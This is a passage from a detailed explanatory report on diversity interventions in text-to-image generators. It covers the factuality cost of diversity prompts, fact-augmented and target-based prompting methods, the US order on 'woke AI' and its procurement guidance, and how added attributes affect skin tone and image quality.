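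| Same, plus recalled facts | 60.89 | 26.28 | 78.08 | 10.38 |
| Same, plus retrieved facts | 69.46 | 14.40 | 79.25 | 0.94 |

The ENTIGEN diversity sentence raised DALL·E 3's average number of surplus racial groups per picture from 1.3 to 2.2 and lowered its group accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points for both race and gender. The other phrase had a similar effect on race. Stable Diffusion's group accuracy for race fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with the ENTIGEN sentence and to 58.6% with the other phrase.

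The two phrases often made pictures less accurate, but far from always. Averaged over both phrases, DALL·E 3's pictures became more diverse in 54.7% of the race entries. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race entries. The corresponding figure for gender was 26%.

Wan and colleagues report a larger headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity. This figure averages relative increases in DALL·E 3's excess diversity, and the gender score started at only 5.22%, so a rise of 16 percentage points counts as a quadrupling. Part of the average is also doubtful, because the published gender scores for "from diverse gender groups" are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four of the benchmark's measures, which suggests a copying error. The changes in percentage points are a better guide to the loss of accuracy.

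DALL·E 3 also showed too many groups with the plain prompt. OpenAI's API rewrote prompts by default, so the plain prompts may already have included some of its diversity wording. Classifier errors could also add to the excess, because one mislabelled face in a crowd can add a race that the image doesn't show. Both problems affect the plain and the modified prompts, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the scores.

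### Giving the model the facts

Wan and colleagues first tried adding "Think step by step", a common way to get a language model to reason before it answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but little for gender. Even when the reasoning established that only men had taken part in an event, it could then include a plan to change that fact to satisfy the request for diversity.

"The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation" proposes a remedy called fact-augmented intervention, which keeps the diversity phrase but adds a description of who was actually there. In one version, GPT-4o describes the group's racial or gender make-up using what it learned in training. In the other, software retrieves Wikipedia passages and supplies them to GPT-4o. In both, GPT-4o condenses the answer into an instruction, such as to show only men, which the software adds to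 the image prompt.

Retrieved facts worked best with the ENTIGEN sentence, raising accuracy above that of the plain prompt for both race and gender. With the other phrase, retrieved facts raised group accuracy for race from 56.6% to 68.6%, but recalled facts did better for gender, at 80.2% compared with 77.5%. Recall needs no search, but it depends on the facts the language model learned in training.

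The test favours the retrieval method, which finds its Wikipedia passages with the same kind of queries that Wan and colleagues used to build the answer key. GPT-4o interprets the passages in both cases. If Wikipedia or GPT-4o is wrong about an event, the picture and the answer key may share the error. The test would be fairer if historians labelled the events for the answer key.

DoFaiR also contains only historical events, so it can show that facts remove false diversity, but not that the method still produces a varied set of people for "a doctor". The method also needs an image generator that can follow long instructions. Stable Diffusion's pictures became so distorted with the longer prompts that Wan and colleagues left it out of this part of the experiment.

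### Newer generators

Later studies used different tests, so their results can't be combined with DoFaiR's. Together they suggest that most newer generators make the opposite error, showing too narrow a range of people.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested both kinds of error with DivBench, a benchmark of 20 open prompts, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai". They made 100 images per prompt with nine generators, including Imagen 3, DALL·E 3, Adobe's Firefly and several versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion. A question-answering model labelled the people in the pictures.

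The generators were scored on precision, the share of groups in the pictures that belonged there, and recall, the share of groups belonging there that appeared. Nearly all had high precision and low recall, so they rarely drew a female pope but also drew a narrow range of farmers. Firefly had the best recall and was the most likely to add diversity where it didn't fit. It also had the best combined score, because that score weights both errors equally. Someone who minds a false historical picture more than a stereotyped one would rank the generators differently.

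Friedrich and colleagues then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering images towards random genders and races increased variety but also changed people whose identity the prompt had already determined. A context-aware version first had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about which genders and ancestries the person could have, repeated this several times, and took the majority answer. Adding those attributes to the prompt gave the best precision and recall of all the methods, including Firefly.

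This is encouraging evidence that a system can match the context of a prompt and still produce varied images. But 60 prompts is a small set, and some of its labels are odd. For example, "olympic medal winner" appears among the prompts with an assigned race.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller check that also shows the danger of a rule that ignores context. Giving Stable Diffusion 3 equal numbers of attribute modifiers for each gender slightly increased the number of women in pictures of "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". The blacksmith result is a weaker example of an error, because church law requires the Pope to be male but nothing as definite determines a blacksmith's gender.

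OpenAI's own tests also suggest that false diversity was less common in 4o image generation than in DALL·E 3. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested four image models, using a test that separates requests for facts from requests about an individual, and DALL·E 3 performed well among them. The paper also proves that its measures of factuality and fairness trade off against each other. For example, if 90% of a group were men, a set of pictures can't both match that share and split evenly between men and women.

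The accurate demographic mix is often harder to determine than these tests imply. *Synthetic History* (2025) covers broad periods and everyday activities for which no reliable demographic record exists, so it uses a language model's estimates. It warns that these are only a rough reference point and carry the model's own biases. Software that consults a language model before drawing a medieval market would face the same uncertainty.

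*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), the most recent study, gave models present-day prompts in which a surname, place or job made some races more likely, then compared the pictures with US census figures. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, Google's Imagen 4 Fast had an average distance of 0.312, close to the best result, 0.310 for Flux Schnell. But Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, and too many white people for prompts about jobs. The study tested the image model directly, so its results may not apply to pictures from the Gemini app, but they clearly don't show Google's earlier overcorrection.

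### The political dispute

The pictures became a political issue in the United States within days. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Elon Musk and other critics called Google "woke". House Republicans shared a New York Post cover story about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer.

Platformer defended the aim of showing diverse people, though not Gemini's results. It argued that a chatbot usually has no information about who is using it, so showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one suits the user, and also compensates for skewed training data. The Australian Academy of the Humanities described the pictures as technical inaccuracies that conservative commentators had used as evidence of an ideological agenda.

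The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* raised a different objection, questioning whether there is any right way to make fake images of Nazis. Correcting the ethnicity of a German soldier in a fake photograph would make it more convincing, and a convincing fake could mislead more people than an absurd one.

Critics were right that Google's policy involved a value judgement, since the company chose to show a range of people when users didn't ask for one. But that choice did not require images of diverse German soldiers, and Google withdrew the feature when they appeared. The known facts are more consistent with a badly specified rule than with a plan to rewrite history.

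### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings. It does not name Google, but the description matches Gemini. The order attributes the errors to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. Google never explained the cause as firmly, and outside evidence points to prompt revision rather than training.

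The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market but must not buy systems that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It therefore directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to respond truthfully to factual requests and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

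Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly through openness, for example by disclosing the system prompt. An instruction to diversify pictures might therefore breach the principle only if it is hidden, though that depends on whether an agency considers the instruction ideological. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

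The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) on December 11, 2025. The guidance required the new terms in all later contracts for language models and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and must give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

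Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and bias test results. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle and omits the order's phrase "such as DEI", but still cites the order as its authority.

Although the order opens with an image generator, its binding terms cover models that produce "natural-language responses". Agencies have to apply the documentation guidance to image generators only "where practicable". But a chatbot that rewrites prompts for an image generator is itself a language model, so an agency buying a product like Gemini could still ask for its rewriting instructions.

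Individual departments have begun to apply the rules. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, dated May 8, 2026, sets out the steps its contracting officers must take.

Critics doubt the order's purpose and its enforcement. When Trump signed it, Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) warned that companies would have to weigh content decisions against the administration's whims, because the government is the technology industry's biggest customer. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts weakly. The guidance sets no test of historical accuracy and no pass mark, so an agency worried about images like Gemini's diverse founding fathers would have to devise its own test or rely on the vendor's.

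## Target-based prompting, which allots images to named groups

In target-based prompting, someone declares what percentage of the pictures should show each group, and software writes a separate prompt for each group and sends it the matching number of times. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, changed who appeared in their pictures without publishing a share for any group. Nizam and Davis published a detailed version of target-based prompting in April 2026, along with a test on four image models.

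### From a target to fifty pictures

The user first picks a target, which can be equal shares, the statistics for a country or the world, or any other mix. If the target uses statistics, the language model GPT-4o finds the subject of the prompt, such as "doctor", and returns a list of groups with a share for each, its sources and a confidence score. It then rewrites the prompt once per group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". The software saves the target, the sources and the prompts in a file, so anyone with the file can compare the pictures with what the user asked for.

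In Nizam and Davis's example for "a doctor", GPT-4o outputs a confidence of 0.82 and shares for four groups. The software multiplies each share by the number of pictures and rounds the result.

| Group | Share (%) | Share of 50 pictures | Rounded | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.2 | 27.60 | 28 | 27 |
| Asian | 19.7 | 9.85 | 10 | 10 |
| Black | 5.8 | 2.90 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 19.3 | 9.65 | 10 | 10 |
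| Total | 100.0 | 50.00 | 51 | 50 |

The rounded numbers add up to 51, so one group has to lose a picture. Nizam and Davis suggest giving leftover pictures to the groups with the largest fractional parts. Rounding every number down gives 27, 9, 2 and 9, which leaves three pictures. These go to the Black, Asian and "other" groups, whose fractional parts are larger than 0.60, and the White group ends up with 27.

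Rounding matters more when the batch is small. With four pictures, the same shares give two White doctors, one Asian doctor, one from the "other" group and no Black doctor. If every user asked for four pictures, nobody would see a Black doctor, although the target is 5.8%. Drawing a group at random for each picture would solve this, but the mix would vary more from batch to batch. The "other" group is also a problem because "a doctor who is other" doesn't specify whom to show, so someone has to decide.

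### Prompts without usable statistics

GPT-4o has instructions to return a confidence of zero and no shares for prompts about groups with no skin-tone statistics, such as smiling people. When confidence is too low, the software uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, about 16.7% each, unless the user has set a different fallback. For a set of 50 images, four types get eight images each and two get nine.

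"A person suspected of a crime" also triggers the fallback, even though US arrest records exist. Nizam and Davis reject those records as a target because the records reflect systemic factors such as policing patterns. Plain prompts about crime produced mostly the darker skin types, IV to VI, while the fallback brought every type within 2 percentage points of an equal share. Plain prompts such as "a smiling person" skewed the other way, with types I and II in more than 80% of the pictures, and the fallback brought these close to an even mix too.

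These prompts give the clearest test of the method because their target is defined by skin tone. The target for jobs is defined by racial group, and equal numbers of White, Asian, Black and "other" doctors need not produce equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. The scores for jobs therefore measure how even the skin tones were, not how closely the pictures matched the declared target.

### Results on four models

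Nizam and Davis sorted thirty jobs into three groups of ten by prestige. High-status jobs include doctor and judge, moderate-status jobs include nurse and librarian, and low-status jobs include janitor and farm worker. The groups' prestige scores overlap, since security guards (48.1) are classed as low-status and postal workers (45.3) as moderate-status.

In images from Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion specialised for photorealism, skin tone closely tracked job status. With plain prompts, 69% of people in high-status jobs had type II skin and fewer than 2% had type V or VI. Types V and VI made up 18% of people in moderate-status jobs and more than 48% in low-status jobs. When the target was equal shares of each skin type, these two types rose to 30% in high-status jobs and 33% in moderate-status jobs. In low-status jobs, type VI alone fell from 34% to 18%.

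The table shows the deviation score from equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, before and after the change. Lower is more even.

| Model | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.179 → 0.023 | 0.122 → 0.027 | 0.087 → 0.039 | 0.129 → 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.313 → 0.012 | 0.110 → 0.020 | 0.019 → 0.007 | 0.147 → 0.013 |
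| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.056 → 0.014 | 0.041 → 0.020 | 0.020 → 0.003 | 0.039 → 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.0371 → 0.0168 | 0.0265 → 0.0029 | 0.0240 → 0.0002 | 0.029 → 0.007 |

Every score fell on four models without any retraining, which is strong evidence that allotting prompts to groups makes the distribution of skin tones more even. Some of the figures are doubtful, though. For DALL·E 2, the percentage improvements that Nizam and Davis report for the three status groups don't match the scores. For example, they give 80.3% for a fall from 0.0371 to 0.0168, which is actually 55%.

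The starting score for high-status jobs on Realistic Vision doesn't match the text either. If at least 69% of the people had light skin and fewer than 2% had dark skin, the score must be at least 0.22, but the table gives 0.179. A higher starting score would make the improvement larger, so a possible error here doesn't weaken the conclusion.

DALL·E 2's final score of 0.0002 for low-status jobs is far below the roughly 0.013 that chance alone would produce for one job with fifty pictures. Nizam and Davis probably pooled the pictures from all ten jobs before calculating it. In a pooled score, skin tones that are too dark among farm workers and too light among security guards can cancel out, so a user who asks for one job may get a less even mix than the table suggests.

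They also tested whether users can choose a target between the statistics and equal shares. Their intermediate target averages the two, so in the example above the target share of Black doctors would be 15.4% instead of 5.8%. For high-status jobs, it produced 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark skin, which falls between the results for plain prompts and those for the equal-shares target, as intended.

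In a stress test, the target was 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people in high-status jobs. Of the fifty pictures, 43 showed type VI skin and none showed type IV or V. The method shifted the results strongly in the requested direction, but nearly everyone it added had the darkest skin tone. A score based on three broad bands doesn't show this lack of variety within a band.

None of the four models is recent. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and found that prompts that produced mostly men also produced almost only type I and II skin, so newer generators still have a skew to correct. It also found that the software measures an area of the face where blush and contouring appear, so make-up may explain part of any apparent difference in skin tone between men and women.

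### Methods that did worse than no intervention

Nizam and Davis ran three other methods on the same thirty jobs with Realistic Vision. ENTIGEN adds a diversity phrase to the prompt. ITI-GEN adds tokens it has learned from reference photographs. Fair Diffusion steers the image towards a group while the network removes the noise, without changing the prompt.

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
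|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| ENTIGEN | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

ENTIGEN and ITI-GEN made the mix of skin tones less even than unmodified prompts did, because they heavily overrepresented dark-skinned people. With ENTIGEN, 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs had dark skin. Fair Diffusion did better than target-based prompting on moderate-status jobs but worsened the existing skew toward dark skin in low-status jobs. It also requires access to the model's internals, unlike target-based prompting, which needs only a text box.

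The comparison is a little unfair to ENTIGEN, which adds the same sentence to the prompt for every image and has no way to produce a set split such as thirds. The result is still useful to a developer choosing between the two methods.

### Do models react more strongly to "dark skin"?

Nizam and Davis attribute the failures to models responding unevenly to words for skin tone. They think captions seldom mention light skin because it is treated as the default, so a model should respond strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin". Prompts meant to vary skin tone would then produce darker skin overall.

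They state this explanation but don't test it. They could test it by sending the prompts "a janitor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin" many times each and counting how often the requested tone appears. They saved the intended group with every picture, so they could also have compared requested and measured tones in the images they already had.

The explanation also fits the two failed methods poorly. The ENTIGEN sentence includes the phrase "irrespective of their skin color" but doesn't mention dark skin. Its result fits better with Fraser and colleagues' account, in which the words "skin color" make the pictures darker. ITI-GEN uses learned tokens instead of words for skin tone, so a shortage of captions about light skin can't directly explain its result. The reference photographs or the training may have caused it.

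Some of Nizam and Davis's own results suggest that "light skin" does not have a weak effect in general. Plain prompts about crime gave mostly darker skin, yet the fallback produced an almost even spread across all six skin types, which it could do only if requests for light skin usually worked. For doctors, "light skin" has little visible effect because most doctors in the pictures already have it, so even a model that responded perfectly would show little change.

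*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) directly measured how three open models responded to requests for six skin tones, from pale to dark, in prompts that also varied hair, clothing, lighting and setting. The models generated 200 pictures for each tone, and people labelled the results. The imbalance differed between models. FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin in only 24.5% of the pictures for which it was requested, which is the weakness Nizam and Davis describe. SDXL had trouble with dark skin and tended to produce brown skin instead.

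Other details in the prompt made a large difference to skin tone. When the scene included snow or night-time, FLUX.1-dev got pale skin right in 33 of 40 pictures. Asking for braided hair made the skin darker even when the prompt said "pale". So a modifier that works in a plain headshot, the only kind of picture Nizam and Davis made, may fail in a more detailed scene.

There is little evidence on the captions. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) paired photographs that had similar content but showed people of different skin tones, and compared their human-written captions. Software scored 68.9 and 61.8 on two tests of telling the two sets of captions apart, where 50 means no detectable difference. People describe lighter- and darker-skinned subjects somewhat differently, but these scores don't show that they mention dark skin more often.

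Lu's results also cast doubt on the measurement. Classifying skin tone by the angle that Nizam and Davis use gave the right one of six tones for only 24.84% of his pictures, when guessing would get about 17%. He deliberately included difficult lighting, and headshots should be easier to classify. Still, the three models he tested produced the requested tone only 56% to 61% of the time, so a fallback that comes within 2 points on every type is surprisingly accurate. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

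### VersusDebias tunes the shares to each model

If a model ignores some modifiers, sending the right number of prompts won't give the right number of pictures. Suppose a model draws 10% women for a plain prompt, and "female" works 80% of the time while "male" always works. Fifty prompts for each gender would produce 40 women and 60 men. To reach half women by adding "female" to only some of the plain prompts, the share that needs the word is:

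share of prompts = (target − default) ÷ (success rate − default) = (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 57%

If "female" always worked, 44% would be enough. The right number depends on the model.

*VersusDebias* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses trial and error to find a suitable share for each group. Its software draws pictures of 103 occupations from plain prompts, and a question-answering model labels each person's gender, race and age. The software compares the labels with a target and adds the name of every group that falls short to a list for that occupation. It then draws new pictures using the list, checks them, and adds the groups that are still short. A group the image model tends to leave out therefore appears on the list more often. After several rounds, the software keeps the version of the list that came closest to the target.

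When a user later types a prompt, a small language model finds the occupation, checks that the prompt doesn't already describe the person's gender, race or age, and matches the job to the nearest of the 103. It then adds a random entry from that job's list to the prompt, so the method also works for a single picture. Building lists of twenty entries took about nine hours on one graphics card, and a developer has to repeat the work for every new model.

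Luo and colleagues used a similarity score to measure how closely the shares matched the target, with 100 meaning an exact match. The combined score rose from 75.6 to 88.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 77.8 to 91.0 for SDXL. PixArt-Σ, a different kind of generator, started below Stable Diffusion 1.5 but finished above it, at 89.5. After looking at the pictures, Luo and colleagues concluded that PixArt-Σ was better at following prompts.

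The tuned method, VersusDebias, scored lower on race than PreciseDebias, an earlier method that adds race and gender in fixed proportions. When Luo and colleagues gave both the same racial target on Stable Diffusion 1.5, VersusDebias scored 86.8 and PreciseDebias scored 96.2. One likely reason is that VersusDebias adds only one attribute per picture, so a prompt that becomes "an elderly surgeon" leaves the surgeon's race to the model's default. PreciseDebias did worse on gender and much worse on age, which it doesn't try to change.

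### FairT2I looks for attributes the user didn't mention

VersusDebias handles three attributes chosen in advance. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) instead uses a language model to identify which attributes an image generator is likely to fill in for a given prompt. For a job, these might be gender, race and age, each with a list of possible values. The software draws a value from each list and adds it to the prompt in a form such as "gender: non-binary".

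When the software uses employment figures, a setting called temperature, T, controls how closely the draw follows them. The chance of drawing a group is proportional to its share raised to the power 1/T, so the draw matches the figures at T = 1 and approaches equal shares as T grows. For the doctors in the first table, T = 2 would give 39.8% White, 23.8% Asian, 12.9% Black and 23.5% other. But Sakurai and Sato used only equal shares in their experiments.

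Twenty people rated sets of nine pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 with GPT-4o as the language model and to 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3. Ratings for matching the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3. In a separate set of 210 pictures of CEOs, the share of white men fell from 86% to about a quarter with GPT-4o, although the software that sorted the pictures treated "White" and "Caucasian" as two labels.

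The method depends heavily on the lists, because dividing images equally among the listed groups doesn't help a group that was left out. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "female" under gender for 14 of 131 occupations and only "male" for 21. When it supplied the lists, the pictures of nurses showed very few men, and 49% of the pictures matched the label "multiracial woman". Sakurai and Sato call this overcorrection and attribute it to the language model's bias.

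GPT-4o made a different mistake with the one-word prompt "inspiration". It listed gender, race, age and profession, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration. Sakurai and Sato blame the sample answer in their instructions, which used gender, race and age. OpenAI had a similar problem when ChatGPT added carefully described humans to a kingdom of potatoes.

### Which target?

All of these methods need a target, and measurement can't determine which target to choose. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) found that most studies that set a target never specify how close a model must come to it. Nizam and Davis don't set a passing score either, though 0.030 is clearly better than 0.129.

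Equal shares are the simplest choice. They need no data, give every group the same visibility, and don't carry past discrimination into new pictures. The best objection is that the outcome depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are White, Black, Asian and other, a quarter of the pictured doctors are Asian. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian raises that share to 40%.

Using workforce statistics as targets ties the images to figures that people can look up. It would also correct much of the existing skew, since generators often exaggerate imbalances in the workforce. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US figures. Sakurai and Sato object that the statistics themselves reflect discrimination and unequal access to education, so matching them isn't automatically fair.

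Nizam and Davis reject arrest records as a target because of how police operate, but they accept employment records, which reflect how employers hire. One could defend treating the two differently by arguing that a stereotyped picture of a suspect does more harm than one of a doctor. That is a reasonable view, but someone who holds it cannot also claim that the statistics alone justify the target.

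The worldwide statistics needed to set these targets may not exist. Nizam and Davis use worldwide figures by default where GPT-4o can supply them. Luo and colleagues found no worldwide data on who does each job, so they had to use US labour figures for gender and age. If a language model generates worldwide racial shares for surgeons, the figures may be guesses, even if they come with a source and a confidence score.

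Luo and colleagues use United Nations figures to set racial targets because world population suits a service with users in every country. But hardly any place has the same racial mix as the world as a whole. The UN also counts people by country, age and sex, not by race, so anyone who wants racial shares has to estimate them.

Given this disagreement, some researchers would let the user decide. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) argues that the user or the application should set the target, and points to DiffusionWorldViewer, a tool that shows people the mix a model produces and lets them adjust it. Letting users choose is sensible, because a textbook publisher and a film studio have different needs. But most people who type "a doctor" will probably never open a settings menu, so they will see the provider's default mix, which the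 provider still has to choose and defend. Smith and colleagues add that correcting skew through prompts shifts the burden of fairness to the user.

### What viewers prefer

People don't always prefer the corrected pictures. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 prompts to avoid stereotypes, then compared the pictures that three generators made from the original and rewritten prompts. By GPT-4o's own count, stereotyped features fell by between 51% and 69%, depending on the type of prompt. But when 17 people in the United States made 153 comparisons between the two versions, they preferred the picture from the rewritten prompt in 47% of them and the original in 43%, and had no clear preference in the rest.

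Some participants said they wanted variety but still found the stereotyped picture closer to what they had imagined. One participant first accepted a set of light-skinned women as matching "a beautiful person", but preferred the more varied set after seeing both. For "a felon", rewriting the prompt more than halved the stereotype score, but the new pictures seemed to match the request less closely.

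The near-tie is weak evidence about target-based prompting in particular, because the rewritten prompts changed clothes, settings and poses but often left the main person's race and gender as they were. "A musician", for example, was still a Black man with a guitar, now on a concert stage. The group was also small, with nine Black, six Asian and two white participants. Still, the study suggests that a provider can't assume users will welcome a correction, even when they support its aim.

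### Targets that exclude

The same setting that raises a group's share can also be used to cut it to zero. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that users could set targets to enforce "exclusionary preferences". Their stress test showed that a lopsided target works well, producing 43 pictures of very dark-skinned professionals.

Anyone can already exclude people by typing "a white doctor", but a target applies to every prompt without appearing in any of them. Suppose a housing company set the tool its staff use for advertisements to a target with no Black people. An employee who typed "a happy family in a new kitchen" would see nothing wrong with any single picture, and might take a long time to notice that none of them showed a Black person.

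Nizam and Davis rely on openness as the safeguard, because the saved file records the target. But the person who sets an exclusionary target may also control the file. The record would protect people better if the software showed the employee the target beside the pictures.

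## What an added attribute does to the rest of the picture and to image quality

Tests of target-based prompting mostly measure the one attribute the user wants to balance. But adding a word such as "female" or "Asian" to a prompt can also change the person's age, clothes or surroundings, and can make the pictures less realistic or more alike. A set of pictures can therefore reach its target for one attribute while becoming more skewed on another.

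### How DebiasPI keeps count

In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) considered a newsroom editor who uses a commercial image generator and can't retrain it. They had ChatGPT write 200 headlines about people who rose to success, such as "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent". The headlines didn't mention names, genders or races. DALL·E 3 then illustrated each one. All but three of the pictures showed a man, and about 90% of the men were white.

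DebiasPI, short for "debiasing by prompt iteration", corrects this with a loop:

1. The user decides how many pictures should show each group, such as 25 women and 25 men.
2. The software sends DALL·E 3 a headline and the list of groups. DALL·E 3 picks a group and returns a picture.
3. The software works out which group the picture shows and subtracts one from that group's number.
4. When a group's number reaches zero, the prompt rules that group out. The loop ends when every number is zero.

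The early pictures in a run reflect the generator's skew, and the later ones correct it. In one run of 50 pictures with nine racial groups, all six Black people appeared within the first 35. An editor who looked at only the first ten could still see a skewed set. Bonna and colleagues suggest splitting a run into smaller batches with the same target, so that the correction starts sooner.

There are two ways to do the third step. The software can query the generator for the group it drew, which Bonna and colleagues call its "internal belief". This needs no extra tools, but the output may name the group the generator picked even if the picture shows someone from another group. Alternatively, a separate classifier can label the finished picture. This can catch such mismatches, but classifiers also make mistakes. For about 40% of the people, one of the two age classifiers the team tried gave an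 age between 19 and 34, while the other gave an age under 19.

The loop usually came close to its target. When the target was 90% women, 45 of 50 pictures showed women. When the target was 90% white people, the published table shows 40 of 50, or 80%, although its caption describes the targets as exactly met.

### Balancing race changed gender and skin tone

Bonna and colleagues then turned off the counting to test the effect of the wording alone. They gave DALL·E 3 either a list of options or the same list with a request for equal shares.

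| What the prompt contained | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of gender or race | 98.5 | 1.5 |
| Two genders as options | 71 | 29 |
| Two genders, with a request for equal shares | 56 | 44 |
| Nine races as options | 54 | 46 |
| Nine races, with a request for equal shares | 52 | 48 |

Listing races in the prompt balanced gender at least as well as asking for gender balance directly. With about 200 pictures per prompt, chance could explain the differences among the last three rows, but not the difference between those rows and the first. The later prompts also asked for a single person facing forward, which may account for some of the difference from the first row.

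Skin tone became less varied. When DebiasPI balanced the nine races with counting turned on, the people in the 50 pictures all had medium brown skin. Even when the target strongly favoured light skin, DALL·E 3 produced none of the four palest shades on the ten-shade Monk scale. The software averaged the colour of the whole face, so shadows may have made pale skin register as darker, and 50 pictures is a small sample. But the result fits with *INFELM* (2025), which found that most generators followed words for gender much more reliably than words for skin tone and attributes the difference to inaccurate descriptions of skin tone in captions.

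Without counting, a prompt that listed both genders and all nine races gave a less even racial mix than one that listed only races. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, rose from 0.02 to 0.06.

The most troubling pictures came from an earlier version of the prompts, which listed races, or races and genders, but didn't ask for a single person. In 93 of 200 cases, DALL·E 3 drew two panels, one from before the person's success and one from after. Both panels should have shown the same person, but in 14 pictures the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter. Counting faces by skin tone would not reveal this change, because those 14 pictures contain equal numbers of darker and lighter faces.

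### "A male housekeeper"

DebiasPI relies on the generator being able to draw each group on request. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested how often that works by adding a gender, race or age to occupation prompts for DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. They made 250 pictures per prompt and used software to label them. Both models are now old, so the results don't describe current generators. The table shows the gender failures they report for Stable Diffusion.

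| Prompt | Pictures showing the other gender (%) |
|---|---|
| A male administrative assistant | 60 |
| A male receptionist | 53 |
| A male housekeeper | 25 |
| A female police officer | 24 |
| A female roofer | 19 |
| A male paralegal | 18 |
| A female cook | 10 |
| A drafter, specified as female | 10 |

These examples illustrate failures and don't represent average results. Given "housekeeper" alone, Stable Diffusion generated almost only women. Adding "male" raised the share of men to 75%. To get half men, a user would have to add it to about two-thirds of the prompts. For administrative assistants, even adding "male" to every prompt would produce only 40% men.

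DALL·E 2 followed the modifiers more often. For prompts such as "male childcare worker", 5% of its pictures showed women, though some of those may have been mislabelled. It followed racial modifiers less reliably, and white people appeared in at least 9% of the pictures for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator".

Naik and Nushi also checked whether the corrected pictures were as realistic. They collected photographs from Bing for prompts such as "female doctor" and compared them with the generated pictures using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers called features, and the formula compares the two sets:

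FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m is the average of the features in a set, C describes how they vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means the generated set is more like the photographs.

When DALL·E 2 drew announcers, the FID was 201 with no gender in the prompt, 164 for "male announcer" and 237 for "female announcer". The plain prompt mostly produced men, so the worse score was for the gender the model seldom drew by default. The same pattern held for most occupations. Pictures of men scored better for CEOs, roofers and bus drivers, and pictures of women for nurses and childcare workers.

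A set of good-looking pictures can still have a high FID if it lacks variety. DALL·E 2's female announcers were mostly East Asian, and Naik and Nushi suspect that this raised the score. If so, adding "female" to the prompt corrected the gender skew but introduced a racial one. The scores for men and women are also harder to compare because they rely on different sets of photographs.

### Quality across groups in newer models

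Recent evidence also suggests that generators depict some groups with less variety. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* treats variety as part of image quality and uses face-recognition software to score how similar the faces are. In Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, people a classifier labelled as Black looked more alike than people in the other racial groups.

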